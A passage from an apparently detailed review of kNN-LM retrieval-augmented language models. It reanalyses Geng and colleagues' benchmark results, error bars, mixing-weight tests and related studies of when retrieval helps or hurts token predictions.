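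Some of the gain came from repeated text, as it had in Drozdov and colleagues' experiments. Geng and colleagues removed every test document that shared a run of eight tokens with the datastore and measured perplexity on the rest. Llama-2's gain fell from 8.4% to 1.3% on Wikipedia text but stayed at 8.0% on mathematics. Llama-3 kept gains of 2.5% on Wikipedia and 2.1% on mathematics. For Mistral, the datastore slightly raised perplexity, from 12.58 to 12.72 on Wikipedia and from 8.29 to 8.32 on mathematics. Geng and colleagues write that the kNN-LMs still had lower perplexity after this filtering, but their figures support that only for the two Llama models.

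### Classification

The nine classification tasks test sentiment, topic classification and entailment. In four of the sentiment tasks, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. Customer Reviews (CR) contains product reviews, while Rotten Tomatoes, MR and SST-2 contain film reviews. Geng and colleagues also group HYP with the sentiment tasks, though there the model labels news articles as neutral or partisan. The topic classification tasks are AG News, which has four topics, and Yahoo! Answers, which has ten. In the entailment tasks, RTE and CommitmentBank (CB), the model decides whether one sentence implies another.

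Geng and colleagues call these tasks memory-intensive, by which they mean that matching patterns in the text is enough to solve them.

The table gives each base model's accuracy and the change, in percentage points, when each datastore is added. Geng and colleagues do not list their test set sizes. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) gives the counts for CB and RTE, and *Data Quality Enhancement on the Basis of Diversity with Large Language Models* (2024) gives those for Rotten Tomatoes, SST-2 and AG News. Counts marked "~" are inferred from the spacing of the published scores. For example, every MR score is a multiple of 0.05 points, which fits a set of 2,000 reviews.

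| Task | Test items | Llama-2 | Wiki | Math | Llama-3 | Wiki | Math | Mistral | Wiki | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | ~2,000 | 74.55 | +2.40 | −0.85 | 79.10 | +1.35 | +0.30 | 81.90 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 1,066 | 80.20 | +0.57 | −0.37 | 77.49 | +1.22 | −0.10 | 80.96 | +0.75 | −0.28 |
| MR | ~2,000 | 82.40 | +0.60 | −0.10 | 84.75 | +0.10 | −1.05 | 78.90 | +0.05 | 0 |
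| SST-2 | 1,821 | 84.02 | +0.66 | +0.60 | 86.54 | +0.50 | +0.56 | 81.82 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| HYP | ~516 | 64.15 | 0 | −13.76 | 59.30 | 0 | 0 | 56.59 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| AG News | 7,600 | 81.30 | +0.16 | +0.49 | 79.17 | +0.16 | +0.94 | 73.57 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Yahoo! Answers | ~3,000 | 59.37 | −0.54 | −0.27 | 58.87 | +0.06 | −2.04 | 56.63 | 0 | 0 |
| RTE | 277 | 66.06 | +0.37 | −0.36 | 70.76 | −9.39 | 0 | 76.17 | 0 | 0 |
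| CB | 56 | 50.00 | +1.79 | +1.79 | 64.29 | +7.14 | +1.78 | 71.43 | −3.57 | +3.57 |

With the Wiki datastore, scores rose in 18 of the 27 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 4. Most of the changes were small. The average change over the nine tasks was +0.67 points for Llama-2, +0.13 for Llama-3 and −0.27 for Mistral, compared with +2.5 for GPT-2 large on the same tasks under its best scoring method. The two entailment sets are small and their scores are noisy. Without them, the average change was +0.55 for Llama-2, +0.48 for Llama-3 and +0.17 for Mistral.

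Customer reviews gained most consistently. The datastore contains 18 million tokens of Amazon reviews, so close matches should be easy to find.

The Math datastore gave no consistent benefit, as scores rose in 10 cases and fell in 12. It also produced the largest change in the study, lowering Llama-2's accuracy at recognising partisan news from 64.15% to 50.39%, about chance level. The second-largest change was also a loss on a classification task, from 70.76% to 61.37% for Llama-3 on RTE with the Wiki datastore. Retrieval can therefore hurt accuracy on pattern-matching tasks, even though the Wiki datastore slightly improves it on average.

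### Knowledge questions

Six benchmarks test knowledge of the world. Natural Questions contains real Google queries. People wrote the HotpotQA questions after reading two passages, so that answering usually requires facts from both. The two ARC sets, Easy and Challenge, contain multiple-choice science questions from school exams. OpenBookQA also covers school science, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from mathematics to law.

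Scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA are token F1 because the models write out their answers, and scores on the other benchmarks are accuracy. *Augmenting Pre-trained Language Models with QA-Memory for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) gives the sizes of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and *On Zero-Initialized Attention* (2025) gives the size of MMLU.

| Benchmark | Test items | Llama-2 | Wiki | Math | Llama-3 | Wiki | Math | Mistral | Wiki | Math |
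|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 23.18 | −0.65 | −2.04 | 23.64 | +0.36 | −0.60 | 20.63 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 22.72 | −0.19 | −1.46 | 25.14 | −0.66 | −0.51 | 20.96 | −0.16 | −0.48 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 41.81 | −3.50 | −0.77 | 44.88 | −0.94 | −1.62 | 46.42 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 57.49 | −0.08 | −0.67 | 58.83 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 60.94 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
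| OpenBookQA | ~500 | 57.00 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 55.80 | −2.00 | −1.20 | 58.80 | −1.40 | −1.00 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 39.22 | −0.54 | −0.69 | 42.67 | −0.35 | −0.21 | 41.91 | −0.11 | −0.36 |

Scores fell in 35 of the 36 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3 on Natural Questions with the Wiki datastore, which gained 0.36 points.

Geng and colleagues found the results on Natural Questions and HotpotQA the most surprising, because both benchmarks and the Wiki datastore draw on Wikipedia. The results are less surprising given that the datastore contains only a small share of Wikipedia. A Google query can concern almost any article, and the datastore has no text from most of them. These scores show that a kNN-LM does not benefit from a small sample of Wikipedia, but they do not show whether it would benefit from all of it. The datastore's content did make some difference, since the Wiki datastore did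 better than the Math datastore in five of the six comparisons on these two benchmarks.

In the same passage, Geng and colleagues mention a "three-point decrease" from the Wiki datastore. This figure fits only Llama-2 on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 41.81% to 38.31%. It could easily be misread as referring to Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where the changes range from −0.66 to +0.36.

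ARC-Challenge is unusually hard for a system that matches similar contexts. It contains only questions that two simple programs, one using text retrieval and the other word co-occurrence, both answered wrongly (*Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, 2018). This selection removed many questions where the most similar text points to the answer. The losses were larger on ARC-Challenge than on ARC-Easy in five of the six comparisons, which fits this explanation, though most of the differences are small.

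### Commonsense, mathematics and logic

The remaining five benchmarks rely less on recalling facts. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the best continuation of a passage. DROP consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. According to *Division-of-Thoughts* (2025), these questions require operations such as counting or arithmetic and a deeper understanding of the passage than earlier datasets did. GSM8K consists of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a group of 23 tasks on which earlier models had all scored below the average human rater, according to *From Deferral to Learning* (2025).

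Geng and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt for GSM8K, three for BBH, and none for any other benchmark. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) gives the sizes of GSM8K and WinoGrande.

| Benchmark | Test items | Llama-2 | Wiki | Math | Llama-3 | Wiki | Math | Mistral | Wiki | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 69.37 | +0.95 | −0.39 | 73.95 | 0 | +0.24 | 74.19 | +0.47 | −0.55 |
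| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 64.46 | −0.79 | −0.92 | 65.99 | −1.28 | −0.84 | 69.08 | −0.87 | −0.97 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 32.39 | −0.25 | −0.08 | 45.55 | −0.53 | −0.01 | 46.93 | −0.24 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 14.83 | −2.78 | −1.35 | 45.72 | −1.44 | −0.09 | 36.30 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| BBH | about 6,000 | 30.69 | +1.39 | +0.13 | 39.67 | −0.66 | +0.25 | 43.37 | −0.68 | −0.28 |

These results are more mixed. HellaSwag and DROP scores fell in every comparison, while WinoGrande and BBH scores rose in some and fell in others. The largest gain was on BBH, where Llama-2 with the Wiki datastore rose from 30.69% to 32.08%. On GSM8K, Llama-2's score fell from 14.83% to 12.05% with the Wiki datastore, a relative drop of nearly a fifth, and to 13.48% with the Math datastore.

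Mistral improved slightly on GSM8K with both datastores, but Geng and colleagues do not count this as a success because Mistral's settings barely change its predictions, so the datastore mainly adds some randomness. Across all eleven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the Wiki datastore moved scores up or down by an average of 1.08 points for Llama-2, 0.77 for Llama-3 and 0.43 for Mistral. The smaller effect on Mistral is therefore partly a result of its settings, and does not show that stronger models handle bad neighbours better.

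Retrieval from the Math datastore lowered mathematics scores less than retrieval from Wiki did, but it produced no clear gain. All three models scored higher on GSM8K with Math than with Wiki, and both Llama models also scored higher on DROP. The books in the Math datastore may have been too advanced, since only 38 of the 407 real textbooks in the source collection were for schools.

Training on the same kind of text had a different effect. When Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further on the textbook part of their collection, its scores rose on all six mathematics benchmarks they tested. The gains ranged from 1.6 points on GSM8K to 9.1 on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. On MMLU's mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 44.92% to 48.93%. Their prompts evidently differed from those of Geng and colleagues, because Mistral without the extra training scored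 47.38% on GSM8K in one study and 36.30% in the other. The GSM8K gain is also small enough to be chance. Still, the overall results suggest that the textbooks contain useful material for these problems, and that looking up single tokens in them is a poor way to use it.

### How much could be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so a score would vary somewhat if the sample were different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate this variation. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is

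SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

If two systems answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² ).

A difference is usually considered statistically significant if it exceeds about two standard errors. The table applies this calculation to the largest changes and several others. For F1 scores, the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error, because scores vary less with partial credit than with all-or-nothing marking.

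| Result | Change in points | Change in questions | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYP, Llama-2 with Math | −13.76 | −71 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| RTE, Llama-3 with Wiki | −9.39 | −26 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| CB, Llama-3 with Wiki | +7.14 | +4 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-2 with Wiki | −3.50 | −41 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama-2 with Wiki | −2.78 | about −37 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| CR, Llama-2 with Wiki | +2.40 | +48 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
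| Natural Questions, Llama-2 with Math | −2.04 | (F1) | at most 1.0 | at least 2.1 |
| OpenBookQA, Llama-3 with Wiki | −2.00 | −10 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2 with Math | −1.46 | (F1) | at most 0.7 | at least 2.1 |
| BBH, Llama-2 with Wiki | +1.39 | about +84 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| HellaSwag, Llama-3 with Wiki | −1.28 | about −129 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The study contains 120 score changes, one for each combination of 20 tasks, three models and two datastores. By this calculation, only five exceed two standard errors, and all five are losses.

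However, this calculation overstates the uncertainty of most of the results, because both systems answered the same questions. The kNN-LM usually gives the same answer as its base model, so a hard sample of questions lowers both scores. Miller recommends a paired calculation, which uses the difference on each question and gives a smaller standard error when the two systems' scores are positively correlated. On a benchmark scored right or wrong, this standard error depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-2 lost a net 41 questions with the Wiki datastore. If 150 answers changed, the standard error would be about 1.0 point and the loss would be 3.4 standard errors. If 400 changed, the standard error would be about 1.7 points and the loss would be 2.1 standard errors. Geng and colleagues do not publish these counts, so the strength of the individual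 results remains uncertain.

The results on CB are weak evidence, even with a paired calculation. CB has 56 items, so one question is worth 1.79 points, and Llama-2's gain there is a single extra correct answer. Its gain on RTE with the Wiki datastore is also one question, out of 277. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual formulas give unreliable error bars for such small test sets, but an exact calculation is simple. Llama-3 gained four questions on CB with the Wiki datastore. The evidence would be strongest if only four answers changed and all became correct. Even then, if gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight.

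DROP's 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, so a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong together. Miller found that accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error of a model's DROP score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Clustering could increase the standard error of a paired difference by less, but none of the six losses on DROP is larger than 0.55 points, and each is weak evidence on its own.

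### Do the losses form a pattern?

Many small changes in the same direction can together be convincing even when no single change is. Geng and colleagues tested their changes as a group with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and estimates how often chance would divide the ranks at least this unevenly between gains and losses. That estimate is the p-value, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

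| Tasks | Datastore | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Wiki | 0.036 |
| Classification | Math | 0.661 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Wiki | 0.0007 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Math | 0.000001 |

By this test, the Wiki datastore's gains on classification are significant, and so are the losses on knowledge and reasoning, which averaged 0.56 points with each datastore.

The two p-values for knowledge and reasoning match a test that treats all 33 combinations of model and benchmark as independent, even though the three models answer the same questions and may well share weaknesses. A stricter test first averages the three models' changes on each benchmark, leaving 11 values. With the Wiki datastore, 9 of the 11 averages are losses, and the p-value is about 0.02. With Math, 10 are losses, and the p-value is about 0.002. The evidence still points to losses, but it is much weaker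 than the reported p-values suggest. The results for the two datastores are also not fully independent, because both are compared with the same base-model scores. If the base model happened to do well on a benchmark, that benchmark would show a loss with either datastore.

The classification gains are not statistically significant after the same averaging over models. With the Wiki datastore, the average score rises on seven of the nine tasks, but the p-value is about 0.25. Three of the nine tasks use film reviews, so even these averages are not fully independent.

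The preprint that Geng and colleagues released in August 2024 raises further doubt about the gains. Its scores for Rotten Tomatoes and MR differ from the published ones, while its scores on the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks are the same. With the Math datastore, Llama-2's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 79.74% to 82.55% in the preprint but fell from 80.20% to 79.83% in the published table. The Wiki datastore mostly lowered scores on these two tasks in the preprint but raised them for all three models in the published version. A Wilcoxon test on all 27 Wiki classification changes gives a p-value of about 0.4 with the preprint's scores and 0.02 with the published ones, somewhat below the 0.036 that Geng and colleagues report. The evidence for a gain on classification therefore depends on revised scores for two similar sets of film reviews.

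### Limits on datastore and model size

Geng and colleagues note that their computing budget limited their datastores to at most 610 million tokens. They consider it unlikely, though not impossible, that a larger datastore of general web text would improve reasoning. The limit matters more for knowledge questions, because a larger datastore would contain many more of the answers. They checked separately whether missing answers or a badly chosen mixing weight could explain the losses.

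The other limit is that all three base models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and Geng and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently. The results from these three models don't show in which direction the effect would change. Perplexity gains were smaller for Llama-3 and Mistral than for Llama-2, but the datastore also had half the weight with these two models, so their smaller losses on reasoning tasks may be due more to the settings than to the models.

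## Tests that supply the right answer or re-tune the datastore's weight

The benchmark losses could have three causes. First, the datastore may lack the text that answers the question, or the search may miss it. Second, the search may find the text, but the mixing weight λ may give it too little influence or give irrelevant neighbours too much. Third, the search may find every fact needed, but the system cannot combine them. A larger datastore would help with missing text and a better λ with poor weighting, but neither would let a kNN-LM infer that the town Copsi went to is the one where the Ouse and the Foss meet.

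Geng and colleagues ran two tests to narrow this down. In one, they put the answers in the datastore, so missing text could not explain an error. In the other, they tuned λ on examples from the benchmarks instead of choosing the value that gave the lowest perplexity.

### Putting the answers in the datastore

The answer-supplied test used a separate datastore for each of three benchmarks. Each datastore included the benchmark's training and test examples, so the correct answer was always among the k nearest neighbours. The base-model scores are identical to those of Llama-3-8B in the main experiments, so the test evidently used that model.

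| Benchmark | Score without datastore | Score with answers supplied | Perplexity without datastore | Perplexity with answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 55.80 | 95.60 | 255.76 | 9.41 |
| Natural Questions | 23.64 | 46.40 | 112.56 | 8.91 |
| HotpotQA | 25.14 | 49.85 | 158.26 | 8.15 |

All three scores rose sharply, which Geng and colleagues take as a sign that better retrieval would help. But the system still failed on many questions whose answers it had retrieved. They conclude that failed retrieval cannot fully explain the poor results on reasoning tasks, and that kNN-LMs have a ceiling on reasoning even with perfect retrieval. Their 2024 preprint went further and described a limit on the usefulness of the whole approach.

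The test shows that finding the answer is not enough, but it is weak evidence of a limit on reasoning because it requires hardly any reasoning. Even on HotpotQA, once the datastore contains a question followed by its answer, the system only has to copy the answer. Its score of 49.85 means that it often failed to do this, so something other than reasoning must have got in the way.

### Was the mixing weight too small?

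The mixing weight is an obvious possible cause. Geng and colleagues do not state the weight for this test, but in the main experiments it was 0.1 for Llama-3. At that weight, even a datastore that gives the right token a probability of 1 cannot change the top choice if the base model favors a wrong token by more than about 0.11. Suppose the base model gives a wrong first word a probability of 0.3 and the right one 0.01, and the datastore gives the right one 1. After mixing at λ = 0.1, the wrong word has a probability of 0.27 and the right one 0.109. The right word is now about eleven times as probable as before, which greatly improves perplexity, but the answer is still wrong.

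The published perplexities fit this explanation. A perplexity of 112.56 corresponds to a typical probability of 1/112.56, or 0.0089, for each correct token. If the datastore then gave every correct token a probability of 1, mixing at λ = 0.1 would raise the typical value to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0089 = 0.108, a perplexity of 9.26. The same calculation for all three benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | Expected perplexity at λ = 0.1 | Expected perplexity at λ = 0.2 | Reported perplexity |
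|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 9.66 | 4.92 | 9.41 |
| Natural Questions | 9.26 | 4.83 | 8.91 |
| HotpotQA | 9.46 | 4.88 | 8.15 |

The reported values are close to those for λ = 0.1, but they do not prove that the weight was 0.1. The calculation treats all tokens as equally hard for the base model, and any variation in difficulty would lower the expected perplexities. A larger weight combined with a less certain datastore could also produce perplexities of 8 or 9. It is unclear whether Geng and colleagues measured perplexity here per token or, as in their main results, per word.

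A small weight would also explain why OpenBookQA came close to a perfect score while the other two benchmarks stayed below 50. OpenBookQA is multiple choice, so the correct option only has to be more probable than three others. If the datastore puts all its probability on a one-token option and λ = 0.1, that option's probability rises from 0.0039 to 0.1035, about 26 times as high, while options with no support from the neighbours lose a tenth of theirs. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA the model writes the answer itself, so the correct token has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary.

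Other things may have lowered the scores on these two benchmarks. Even when the right answer is among the neighbours, the others can outweigh it. Llama-3's main runs with the Wiki datastore used 2,048 neighbours and a temperature of 5. At those settings, if one neighbour matches exactly and the other 2,047 each lie at a distance of 38, the others together have as much weight as the match. A wrong first token can also divert later searches from the rest of the stored answer, and some correct answers may have received a lower token F1 because of their wording.

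In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) came close to repeating the test with a large weight. They took 200 questions that a base model had answered wrongly and wrote the questions and answers into an empty store. Their system searches the store once per question, and a small classifier, the gate, then accepts or rejects the retrieved answer. If the gate accepts it, the system mixes it in token by token with a weight of 0.8. Exact match rose from 0.5% to 99.5% for Mistral-7B and from 0.5% to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B.

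This result is nearly guaranteed once the gate accepts the right entry, because a weight above one half on a single token makes that token the most probable. Besides using a different weight from a kNN-LM, the design retrieves a whole answer and adds a token that marks the end. But the result still shows that models of this size can reproduce stored answers almost perfectly when the mixing method allows it. The way the kNN-LM used the answers therefore explains the low scores in the answer-supplied test better than a limit on reasoning does.

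### Tuning the weight on the tasks

The second test suggests that a larger weight would not remedy the losses in the main experiments, even though a small weight can hold back a correct answer. Geng and colleagues used a small set of labelled examples to search for the weight λ that gave the correct answers the highest log-probability with the Wiki datastore. They started at λ = 0.5 and tried eight numbers of neighbours, from 16 to 2,048, and four temperatures.

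λ moved towards 0 on OpenBookQA and HotpotQA, the only two benchmarks the preprint reports, and also on Natural Questions, which the published version adds. On three sentiment tasks, the best weights were higher, at 0.19 for Rotten Tomatoes, 0.22 for Customer Reviews and 0.09 for SST-2. The procedure was more lenient on these tasks, because each step scored only the word with the lowest loss in the label's group. Even so, the difference fits the main results, where product reviews gained most consistently from the datastore.

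A weight of 0 is a more demanding finding than it may seem. As *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* points out, mixing raises the probability of a correct token whenever the datastore gives it more than the base model does, whatever the value of λ above 0. To see what this implies for a whole set of answers, take the slope of the average log-probability at λ = 0:

slope = average over the answer tokens of [ p_kNN(correct token) ÷ p_LM(correct token) ] − 1

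The average log-probability has a single peak as λ varies, so the best λ is above 0 exactly when the average ratio is greater than 1. A few large ratios can be enough to raise the average above 1. If the datastore gave one correct token a probability of 0.5 where the base model gave it 0.001, that token's ratio would be 500, and the best λ would be above 0 in any set of fewer than 500 tokens, even if the neighbours missed every other token. In the examples that Geng and colleagues used, the Wiki datastore evidently supplied almost no correct tokens to which the base model had given very low probability.

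They don't say how many examples they used, and a small set could miss occasional successes. If it contained 60 answer tokens and the datastore helped with none of them, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. The search also chose λ to maximise log-probability, whereas the benchmarks measure accuracy or F1, so a different λ might score higher.

The result is also weak evidence about other datastores. The Wiki datastore covers so little of Wikipedia that it would often lack the answer to a Natural Questions or HotpotQA question. When the answer is missing, the best weight is 0, even for a system that would use the right text well. Tuning the weight can stop the losses by switching the datastore off, but it can't show whether the datastore was useless because of its content or because of how the system used it.

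The two tests suggest that no single weight suits every question. A weight of 0.1 was apparently too high for these benchmarks with the ordinary datastore, but it would have been too low with the answers in the datastore.

### Separating retriever errors from reader errors

The answer-supplied test leaves out the case where the datastore has all the necessary facts but not the answer. BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) had already studied this case in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, using older and mostly smaller models. They divided each system into a retriever, which selects statements, and a reader, the language model that uses them to answer.

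Their main benchmark, EntailmentBank, has questions that take several steps of reasoning. Each question in the harder version comes with up to 25 short statements. Up to 12 are needed to answer it, and the rest are distractors. One question asks what type of body Phobos is. The answer, a moon, follows from the statements that Phobos orbits Mars, that Mars is a planet and that moons orbit planets. But only the first statement mentions Phobos, so a search for text similar to the question tends to miss the other two.

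BehnamGhader and colleagues gave each retriever the number of statements to find. The best, a neural retriever called Contriever, had an accuracy of 47% in selecting the right statements. DPR, a widely used alternative, reached only about 15%. The kNN-LM had a further disadvantage because it stores each statement as a series of partial sentences. Even when it retrieved 100 of these partial sentences, it covered only about 97% of the needed statements, although each question had no more than 25 statements.

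They then paired Contriever with a roughly 250-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions. An answer counted as correct if its token F1 was at least 0.5.

| Retrieval result | Questions | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed statements found | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| At least one missing | 290 | 54 | 19% |

BehnamGhader and colleagues' counts suggest that perfect retrieval would have left most of the errors uncorrected, contrary to their conclusion that the retriever was more responsible for the failures. If perfect retrieval had raised accuracy to 34% on all 340 questions, the system would have answered about 116 correctly instead of 71, fixing about 45 of the 269 errors. Even 45 may be an overestimate, because the retriever probably succeeded more often on easy questions that needed few statements.

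F1 also overstates the reader's share of the failures, because it gives many correct answers low scores. BehnamGhader and colleagues gave Flan-T5 a single statement that contained the answer and checked 50 of its responses by hand. They found that 32% were correct but had a low F1 score, usually because of their wording or extra detail. Another 18% were not based on the statement.

Larger readers did better. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 reached an F1 of 51.8 with statements selected by Contriever, and 59.7 when given one statement containing the answer. Retrieval errors and faulty reasoning together therefore lowered this model's score by about eight points. The difficulty of combining statements may matter much less for larger readers than for the small one.

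The kNN-LM had the lowest score, with an F1 of 8.1 compared with 39.7 for Contriever with Flan-T5, and supplying more of the needed statements made no visible difference. BehnamGhader and colleagues had tuned its mixing weight on EntailmentBank and found 0.65 best, which is large enough for the datastore to override any first choice by the language model. A large weight is evidently not enough when the answer has to be worked out from several statements. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because this kNN-LM was trained only to predict Wikipedia text, whereas the other systems had all been trained to answer questions. In a second task, the systems only had to rank the correct sentence above similar false ones. The kNN-LM was again the weakest overall, scoring 62.7% on the harder version of EntailmentBank against 91.6% for Contriever with Flan-T5.

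The best weight of 0.65 also shows how much the tuned value depends on the datastore. The best setting gave the datastore most of the influence when each question came with its own small set of mostly relevant statements, but none when Geng and colleagues used a large collection of news and a little Wikipedia. The base models also differed, with about 250 million parameters in one study and seven or eight billion in the other, and a weaker model gains more from its neighbours.

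### Weights that change from token to token

A system could set the weight λ separately for each token instead of choosing one large or small value. In 2022, Drozdov and colleagues did this by basing λ on the similarity between the current context and the closest retrieved one. They sorted the positions in a validation text by this similarity, divided them into 32 equal groups and tuned λ within each group. For a new context, the system uses the weight tuned for that level of similarity. An earlier method by He and colleagues predicted the weight from the context alone, so it could not account for whether the search had found anything useful.

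The variable weight lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50, a further 3.8%. On a collection of older books, perplexity fell less, from 43.93 to 43.58. Measuring similarity by shared words instead of hidden vectors worked almost as well, with a perplexity of 15.54 on WikiText-103.

Much of this extra gain came from recognising near-copies. After Drozdov and colleagues filtered out passages that overlapped with the test text, the variable weight lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 only from 18.05 to 18.03. It still helped a little on the books, where perplexity fell from 44.97 to 44.78. They tested only text prediction, so their results don't show whether a variable weight would improve answers to questions, where near-copies of the test item should be rare.

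*Online Domain-aware LLM Decoding for Continual Domain Evolution* (2026) gives the base model more weight relative to the datastore when the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. This protects confident correct answers but also confident mistakes, which are the errors a datastore is most needed to correct. *kNNProxy* (2026) estimates the retrieval error at each token and gives the retrieved neighbours more weight where that error is below the median. It is designed to detect machine-written text, so it offers no evidence on benchmark accuracy.

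The case for a selective weight is clearest in *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026), which shows that nearest-neighbour distributions tend to be far more concentrated than the base model's. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the datastore gave a single token at least 95% of the probability at 87% of positions, while Mistral-7B did so at only 22%. The datastore was built from the same text, so neighbours for a new question may agree less. When the datastore's distribution is this concentrated, a fixed weight must be small to protect the base model's confident answers.

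Even a fairly small weight can make many correct answers wrong. Han and colleagues tested a trained memory of the kind Wei and colleagues introduced, with a weight of 0.3, on 38,627 questions. It corrected 633 of the base model's wrong answers but made 482 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only 0.39 percentage points. An ideal rule that switched the memory off whenever it would make a correct answer wrong would have gained about 1.6 points.

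Learned rules have so far fallen far short of that ideal. Han and colleagues trained a gate on question-answering data to adjust their own, differently trained memory at each token. The gate raised average exact match by 0.07 points and lowered F1 by 0.02. Lu and colleagues trained a router that sets the weight of a trained memory from the base model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the memory. On WikiText-103, GPT-2 large had a perplexity of 10.45 on its own, 9.58 with a well-chosen fixed weight and 9.61 with the router. The router saves the work of finding a good fixed weight but does not improve on it.

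Lu and colleagues had more success with one decision per question. They filled their store with questions and answers from each benchmark's training set. The store added between 0.75 and 1.23 points on three benchmarks when the router weighed it as another source at each token, and between 7.87 and 8.86 points when they used the gate with the fixed weight of 0.8. They attribute the difference to the router's training, when the store was empty or nearly empty and the router learned to give it little weight. The gate bases its decision on measures of the retrieval, such as how well the stored question matches the new one and how far the best match is ahead of the next.

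The gate also left almost all correct answers unchanged. After adding the 200 new facts to the store, Lu and colleagues asked each of the two models 200 unrelated questions that it had answered correctly before, and only one of the 400 answers changed. Llama-3.1 had correctly dated the film *Call Me by Your Name* to 2017, and the system replaced this with "May 11, 2018", an answer stored for another question. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes should become more common in a larger store, because more entries could match each question. Their store also holds complete answers to individual questions, whereas a kNN-LM datastore built from ordinary text provides only the next token of many loosely similar passages, which gives a gate much less information to use.

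## Which words retrieval changes, and how individual answers go wrong

A datastore lowers perplexity by making some tokens much more likely, though it makes many others slightly less likely. Researchers have since measured which tokens gain and which lose, and their results limit the early claim that a kNN-LM helps most with rare facts. The results also help explain the wrong answers that Geng and colleagues published alongside their scores.

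### Most tokens become less likely

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, counted how often retrieval helped predict individual tokens. They used GPT-2 small, trained further on WikiText-103, with a datastore of the same text and a mixing weight of 0.25. Retrieval lowered perplexity, which averages over all tokens, from 14.8 to 12.6, but it raised the probability of the correct token only 42% of the time and lowered it the other 58%. For verbs, pronouns and adjectives, it raised that probability less than 40% of the time.

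In one of their examples, a musician says that art should break down the divisions between "people". The base model gave "people" a probability of 0.26 and "the" 0.20. After mixing, both had 0.23. The mixing formula implies that the datastore gave "people" about 0.14 and "the" about 0.32. Mixing increases the log loss on "people", the correct token, by only 0.12 nats, but it eliminates that token's lead over "the".

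The two sources do well in such different places that choosing perfectly between them would greatly improve predictions. Xu and colleagues calculated that always using whichever source gave the correct token the higher probability would lower perplexity from 21.75 to 14.23, compared with 19.17 for the best fixed weight.

Wang, Song and colleagues then tested whether the lower perplexity led to better writing. They had the system continue 5,000 passages from WikiText-103, writing 150 tokens after the first 100 of each. With retrieval, MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text, rose slightly, from 0.773 to 0.793. But perplexity under GPT-3, a rough check on fluency, worsened from 13.1 to 14.8. The names in the generated text matched those in the real continuation no better with retrieval (F1 of 0.13) than without it (0.14). A second system, TRIME,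 whose base model had learned to use retrieval during training, did slightly worse on all three measures with retrieval than without it.

Three English teachers and editors also compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the base model's text 51% of the time and the kNN-LM's 49%, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs. A test this small could miss a modest difference in either direction. Both systems made gross errors. The base model wrote about a man born in 1584 who was still working in 1742, and the kNN-LM described a road that curved both north-east and north-west.

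Wang, Song and colleagues found that the datastore's predictions became less certain as the generated text grew. They measured this with entropy, which is higher when the probability spreads over more tokens. The datastore's entropy rose faster than the base model's, and the two distributions grew more different. They suspect exposure bias, where the search starts from text the model has written, which may contain oddities that no text in the datastore shares. They measured only generated text, so their results cannot separate this effect from that of a longer context. If the explanation is right, retrieval should do more harm on a benchmark such as GSM8K, where the model writes out several steps, than on one where it names a single option.

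### Rare tokens gain least

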